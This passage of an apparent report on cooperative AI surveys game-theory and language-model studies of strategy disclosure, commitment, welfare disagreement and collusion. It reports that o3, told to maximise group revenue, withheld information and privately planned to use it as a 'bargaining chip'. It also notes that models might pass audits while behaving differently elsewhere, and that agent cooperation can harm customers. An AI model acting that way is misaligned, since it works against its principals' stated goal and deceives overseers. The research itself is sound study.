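A strategy written in ordinary language can reveal even less about its author's objective. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) held a tournament between nine such strategies. In each encounter, one player, the dictator, had 60 units and could either share them equally with the other player or take them all. Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' strategies and decided which choice the dictator's strategy implied. A player who received v units scored ln(1 + v), so sharing lowered the dictator's score by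 0.68 and raised the recipient's by 3.43. A player therefore gained about as much from receiving one share as they lost by giving five.

For six of the nine strategies, some alternative did at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. The other three all made sharing conditional:

- Mirror shares with anyone who would share with it.
- Cooperation Coalition shares with cooperative players, but not with those who also share with exploiters.
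- Chivalry treats each recipient as that recipient would treat someone who always shares.

Mirror had the highest total score, 59.1, compared with 48.1 for always sharing and 40.4 for always taking.

Glass then modelled authors choosing among the nine documents. Some cared only about their own payoff, some about the total payoff, and some about both. All three kinds settled on the same few conditional strategies, so their choices revealed almost nothing about their objectives. A selfish author benefits from sharing with players who will share in return, and an altruistic author has a reason to make exploitation unprofitable. A recipient that can rely on the published strategy doesn't need to know the author's objective, unless the author could later replace the document or the players move on to a game that the document doesn't cover.

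In the tournament, players could not depart from their documents, because the language model applied the text directly. Outside it, a firm could publish one strategy and deploy an agent that follows another. The results also depend on how the language model interprets the documents. When Mirror meets Mirror, its rule allows both players to share or both to take, and the model chose sharing. Its decisions overall were not peculiar to it, since two other models each agreed with at least 78 of the 81.

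Agents may be able to cooperate even if they can only partly read one another's strategies. In Duclaux and colleagues' model of partial transparency, a program receives a list of the programs its opponent might be, with a probability for each. It cooperates if the programs it would cooperate with have a combined probability of at least a threshold α, which measures its caution. Transparency is the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent that the list removes, so it is 0 if the list reveals nothing and 1 if it identifies the opponent.

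The researchers tested the eight programs from the previous section in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. In one set of tests, the information reflected how similarly the programs behaved. With α = 0.8, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became possible in equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. With α = 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough. Programs that required certainty (α = 1) needed complete transparency.

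The threshold is sharp partly because of a convention the researchers adopted, since some outcomes depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. Under the opposite convention, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no single threshold. Partial transparency also creates a new risk that opponents can exploit even the program that cooperates only when it finds a proof, if its information points to the wrong program.

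None of the programs refers to payoffs, so the experiment is about disclosing decision rules, not objectives. It still suggests that an imperfect check can support cooperation, as long as agents cannot change their behaviour without changing the check's result. An audit that a model can pass while behaving differently elsewhere does not meet this condition.

### Hardware and cryptographic proofs

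Even a reliable audit is useless if the owner replaces the agent afterwards. Secure hardware can guard against this. Some processors compute a digital fingerprint of the program they have loaded and sign it with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. If the fingerprint covers the model's weights, the other party can check whether it matches the audited model's fingerprint. The other party still has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has tampered with the chip.

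Cryptography can provide similar assurance without a trusted chip. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. In principle, a firm could prove that it trained its agent with a particular loss, or that the agent's instructions set a ceiling of 120, while keeping the weights and the rest of the prompt private. For large networks, generating such proofs takes far more computation than the work they certify.

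Both techniques can establish which code ran, which loss the firm used and which model is now in use, but not what the model learned. In the example at the start of this section, even a flawless proof that the firm rewarded savings would not show whether the agent is trying to save money or to finish quickly.

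## When does cooperation fail although objectives are known?

Cooperation can fail even when all the agents know each other's true objectives. In the first section's Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents still defect, because knowing the payoffs doesn't change them. In other games, agents may disagree about which of several good outcomes is fair, or fail to pursue their own objectives. When agents do cooperate, they may harm people outside the group.

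### Why bargaining can fail

War poses a similar puzzle. It is costly for both sides, so there should be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks what could stop rational states from agreeing on one, and finds three causes that are logically possible:

- **Private information.** Each side knows things about its own strength or resolve that the other doesn't, and may gain by misrepresenting them.
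- **Inability to commit.** Both sides prefer some deal to war, but at least one of them would have a reason to break it.
- **Indivisible stakes.** The sides cannot divide what they are fighting over, and no available outcome is acceptable to both.

Disclosure can remove only private information, and only if the other side believes what it is told. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–5, Russia underestimated Japan's army. According to Fearon, Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had announced how good its forces were. Japan could have explained how it planned to win, but that might have made winning less likely.

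Fearon gives little weight to indivisible stakes, since the parties can usually add a side payment, take turns or draw lots. The loser of a draw may refuse to hand over the prize, but that is again a commitment problem.

Repetition makes tit-for-tat possible, but it does not solve every commitment problem. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who both prefer peace to a gunfight. Neither can deter the other by threatening to retaliate in the next round, because whoever is shot will be dead by then.

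The same problem can arise between two countries that divide a territory worth 1. Suppose war costs each of them 0.1 and a surprise attack succeeds with probability 0.8. If both attack at once, each wins half the time and expects 0.4, so both would prefer an even split. But a country that attacks by surprise expects 0.7, so a safe division would have to give each country at least 0.7. In general, no division is safe if

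p_f − p_s > c_A + c_B,

where p_f is country A's chance of winning if it strikes first, p_s is its chance if it strikes second, and c_A and c_B are the two sides' costs. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often this large, and considers shifts in power a more common cause of war.

Suppose two countries dispute a territory that yields an income of 1 a year. Both value next year's income at 90% of this year's. Country A would win a war with probability 0.3 this year and 0.7 in any later year. War costs each side 1, and the winner keeps all the income permanently, which is worth 10. If country B attacks now, B expects to gain 6 and A expects to gain 2. Both would do better with a permanent split that gave B 70% of the income, worth 7 to B and 3 to A. But from next year A can demand 80%, because B will then expect only 2 from war. Even if A gives B all of this year's income, peace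 is worth only 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 to B, less than the 6 it expects from war now, so B attacks.

Two countries can fail to cooperate even when neither has misjudged the other's aims or strength. Learning agents could face the same difficulty if one improves faster than the other, since a promise that suits an agent today may not suit it once it is more capable.

### Learning to make binding promises

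Agents can escape these problems if something holds them to their promises. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, trained selfish agents to use such a device. Each step of their game has three stages:

1. Each agent proposes an action for itself.
2. Each agent sees all the proposals and accepts or rejects the whole set.
3. If everyone accepts, the environment carries out the proposals. Otherwise, each agent chooses its action freely.

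In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent can propose to cooperate, accept only if the other agent proposes the same, and defect if there is no agreement. Mutual cooperation is then a Nash equilibrium, as it is for programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so the agents still have to find the better one.

The agents do so by following the gradients of their own returns. When an agent adjusts its proposals, it accounts for how the change will affect the others' probability of accepting, much as a LOLA learner accounts for another agent's next update. An optional extra term penalises proposals that would leave any agent worse off than having no deal. Zhu and colleagues call this constraint "incentive-compatible", but in this report's terms it is closer to individual rationality. The penalty also gives each agent a small stake in the others'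 returns, as loss mixing does.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that could make commitments learned to propose and accept mutual cooperation almost every time, and to defect if there was no agreement. Independent learners defected, as did agents that could offer each other contracts to transfer rewards. In a second game, two agents started at opposite ends of a row of four cells. On each step, an agent gained 1 for every cell it had advanced, and the other agent lost 2. The agents with commitments learned to stay in their starting cells, while those trained with the other methods did not.

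In a third game, an agent that played A₂ against A₁ got 2 while the other lost 1, and every other combination gave both agents zero. No agreement about a single round could benefit both, but the agents learned to take turns when Zhu and colleagues let them commit to several rounds at once. Each agent then averaged ½ per round.

Zhu and colleagues also tested groups of two to ten agents that could contribute to a common pool. The agents unanimously accepted more than 99% of joint proposals, but larger groups fell further short of the maximum total payoff. Groups of two and three came close to it, while five agents reached 1.99 out of 2.5 and ten reached 3.66 out of 5. The reported totals suggest that the pool pays back 1.5 times the contributions in equal shares, so each contribution of 1 adds 0.5 to the group's total payoff. If so, the result for five agents is about what four contributors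 and one free rider would produce. Each contributor would gain 0.2 from such a deal and the free rider 1.2, so the contributors would still have a reason to accept it.

In these experiments the environment enforced every agreement, whereas firms would have to find or build an enforcement mechanism. The method also relies on known objectives, since even in its decentralised version each agent estimates the others' expected returns from the rewards those agents have received.

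### Agreeing on the facts but not on what is fair

Some games have several good outcomes, and the agents prefer different ones. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two agents choose between B and S. If both choose B, agent 1 gets 4 and agent 2 gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2. If they choose differently, neither gets anything. Neither agent has a reason to break an agreement on B or on S, so commitment isn't the difficulty.

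A welfare function gives every outcome a single score, and so provides a principle for choosing among them. Three common ones choose differently here:

| Welfare function | What it maximises | Choice | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of payoffs | The total | Always B | 4, 1 |
| Nash product | The product of the agents' gains over no agreement | Toss a coin that both can see | 3, 1.5 on average |
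| Equal gains | The smaller of the two gains | Always S | 2, 2 |

The coin toss gives a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either fixed choice. Measuring the payoffs more precisely would not settle the choice, because they have no fixed scale. If agent 1's payoffs were all divided by four, S would have the larger sum and B would have the more equal gains.

Principals could agree on a welfare function before they deploy their agents. *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning* (Clifton and Riché, 2020, working draft) shows how the agents could then enforce it. The paper treats the choice of a learning algorithm as a move in a game between the principals. A pair of algorithms is a learning equilibrium if neither principal gains by submitting a different one. This is stricter than requiring two learners to converge to a Nash equilibrium, because even when they do, a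 principal might do better with another learner.

Their algorithms divide time into blocks. In a normal block, each agent learns the policy that maximises the agreed welfare function and checks that the other is doing the same. If the other deviates, the agent spends the next block learning and playing a policy that keeps the other's reward low, then cooperates again.

Clifton and Riché prove that this is a learning equilibrium if each agent can verify that the other's actions follow the agreed algorithm and both can learn the required policies quickly enough. The proof also assumes that no mistake has permanent effects, which excludes cases like the gunslingers.

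In their experiments, each agent had to infer from the other's actions whether the other was following the agreed algorithm. It compared how well two models explained those actions, one of a cooperative learner and one with no such restriction, and punished the other agent if the cooperative model fitted clearly worse. Two copies of this agent cooperated in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and collected only their own coins in the Coin Game. Against a naive selfish learner in the Coin Game, the punishment worked, but the punisher also earned very little.

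The test needed careful tuning because an agent could mistake an unexpected path for defection when several paths to a coin were equally good. Clifton and Riché also assumed that rewards were known, and left misreporting to later work.

Stastny and colleagues tested what happens when the principals have not agreed on a welfare function. They trained agents with LOLA and with a learned form of tit-for-tat that maximises a chosen welfare function and punishes deviations. Every agent knew the other's rewards. The researchers then paired separately trained agents. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, which each have one obvious form of cooperation, the pairs typically cooperated. In the repeated choice between B and S, separate runs of LOLA had settled on different options, so many pairs failed to coordinate.

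The tit-for-tat agents also played a version of the Coin Game in which cooperation helped one agent more than the other. One welfare function was the total reward, and the other was the total reward minus a penalty for inequality. A score of 1 meant the best possible result under one of these welfare functions, and 0 meant that cooperation had failed completely. The pair scored 0.12 when the first agent maximised the total reward and the second maximised the version with the penalty. When the agents swapped welfare functions, they scored 0.92.

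A likely explanation is that the penalty for inequality allows the less fortunate agent to take some extra coins. A partner whose objective counts only the total treats this as defection and punishes it. If the less fortunate agent has that objective instead, it doesn't take the extra coins, so its partner has nothing to punish.

Flexible agents, which accepted either welfare function, did much better. The score rose from 0.12 to 0.69 when only the second agent was flexible and to 0.91 when only the first was. But a flexible agent can be exploited. In the choice between B and S, a flexible agent 1 gets 2 instead of 4 if agent 2 insists on S. Each principal would like its own agent to insist and the other to give way, as in the game of Chicken.

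Two agents that each insist on their favourite option cannot do well against each other, however their principals design them. Suppose each plays an equilibrium strategy for its favourite option. Agent 1 then gets at most 2, because if it could get more against a partner playing for S, agreeing on S would not be an equilibrium. By the same argument, agent 2 gets at most 1.

More recent experiments show that language models also differ in how they divide gains when both sides know all the relevant values. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the same model bargain over the price of a good. They scored each deal by its Nash product, scaled so that an equal split scores 1 and a deal that gives everything to one side scores 0. With up to six messages, deals between copies of Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.92, about what a 64–36 split would score. Deals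 between copies of Grok 4.7 averaged 0.17. Grok sellers took an average of 98.7% of the gains when they made the first offer, but 17.4% when the buyer did.

### Agents that do not pursue the stated goal

The agents in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) had no such conflict, because they were all instructed to maximise the group's revenue. Ten copies of one language model held 100 pieces of information between them. Each agent always had two tasks, each requiring four pieces, and a public directory showed who held what. Agents could send a piece at no cost and still keep it, but only the agent that completed a task received its revenue.

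A simple program that requested every missing piece, answered every request and submitted every finished task completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. To find out why the models fell short, Yadav and colleagues automated one part of the exchange at a time. When a program makes all the requests, a low score suggests that the model is withholding information. When a program answers all the requests, a low score suggests that the model is bad at asking or at finishing tasks. The table shows the results for five of the eight models, as percentages of the simple program's total.

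| Model | Normal play | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |

OpenAI's o3 could do the task but did not share information. Of the private notes it wrote before acting, 39% contained plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, and one described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never wrote such notes. o3-mini's low score with automated requests is harder to interpret. It answered 95% of requests in normal play, so the low score may partly reflect trouble handling so many automated ones.

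A bonus of a tenth of a task's revenue for each piece sent nearly tripled o3's output, to about 49% of the program's. An agent that valued the group's revenue would not have needed the bonus. Spelling out the best procedure in three short rules doubled GPT-5-mini's output. All eight models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

Erdogan and colleagues studied agents that openly pursued their own gains, and varied how much each knew about the others. In one setting, two agents exchanged units of two resources. Telling them each other's exact values, instead of only which resource the other preferred, raised total gains from 72% to 86% of the maximum for Claude Sonnet 5 but lowered them from 98% to 91% for GPT-6 Sol.

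Exact values can help an agent find a better trade, but the agent can also use them to work out how much more it can demand. With exact values, GPT-6 Sol made more counteroffers that increased its own gain while reducing the total gain. In markets that gave the second agent more opportunities to do this, the second agent gained 11 percentage points and the first lost 22.5. With ten resources, good trades were harder to find, and exact values raised the total gains of nine of the ten models and left GPT-6 Sol's nearly unchanged.

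Full information was most harmful in auctions where three buyers and three sellers each named a single price at the same time. Suppose a buyer values an item at 90 and a seller can supply it for 50. If both know this, the buyer may offer 55 and the seller may ask for 85, so they don't trade and miss a gain of 40. Claude Opus 5.5 realised 95% of the possible gains when agents knew only the ranking of everyone's values and costs, but 64% when they knew the exact figures. Grok 4.7's share fell from 97% to 62%.

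Who receives the information also matters. Erdogan and colleagues also gave the exact values in the trading game to a mediator that proposed the exchange with the highest total gain, which both agents had to accept. This produced nearly optimal results in markets where direct negotiation had worked better with less information. The experiments show how results varied across markets, but not how much a model's behaviour would vary if it replayed the same market.

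### When cooperation harms outsiders

A welfare function counts only the agents it includes. The two firms in the earlier Cournot competition have a true cost of ½ per unit, and the table compares three arrangements for them. The customers' gain is the most they would have paid for what they buy, minus what they pay.

| What the firms do | Price | Profit per firm | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
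| Each gives its agent a false cost of 2/5 | 0.60 | 0.020 | 0.080 |
| Both prove their true costs and agree to use them | 0.67 | 0.028 | 0.056 |
| Both agents maximise the firms' joint profit | 0.75 | 0.031 | 0.031 |

Each step towards cooperation benefits the firms and harms their customers. When the two firms move from honest competition to maximizing joint profit, customers lose 3.5 times what the firms gain. If the welfare function included customers, it would be highest at a price of ½, where the firms earn nothing, so the firms have no reason to include them.

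Sharing cost information can help firms at their customers' expense even if each firm still maximises only its own profit. Suppose each of two firms has a cost that is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.5, independently of the other's. If each knows only its own cost, it expects a profit of 0.0425 and customers expect a gain of 0.0825. If the firms truthfully exchange their costs before deciding how much to produce, each firm's expected profit rises to 0.0456 and customers' expected gain falls to 0.0811.

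When the firms share their costs, each produces less if its rival's cost is low and more if it is high. The price therefore varies less, and customers have fewer chances to buy more when it is low. But the lower-cost firm produces a larger share of the output, so the total gain to firms and customers rises from 0.1675 to 0.1722. Banning the exchange would protect customers but lose some of the cost savings.
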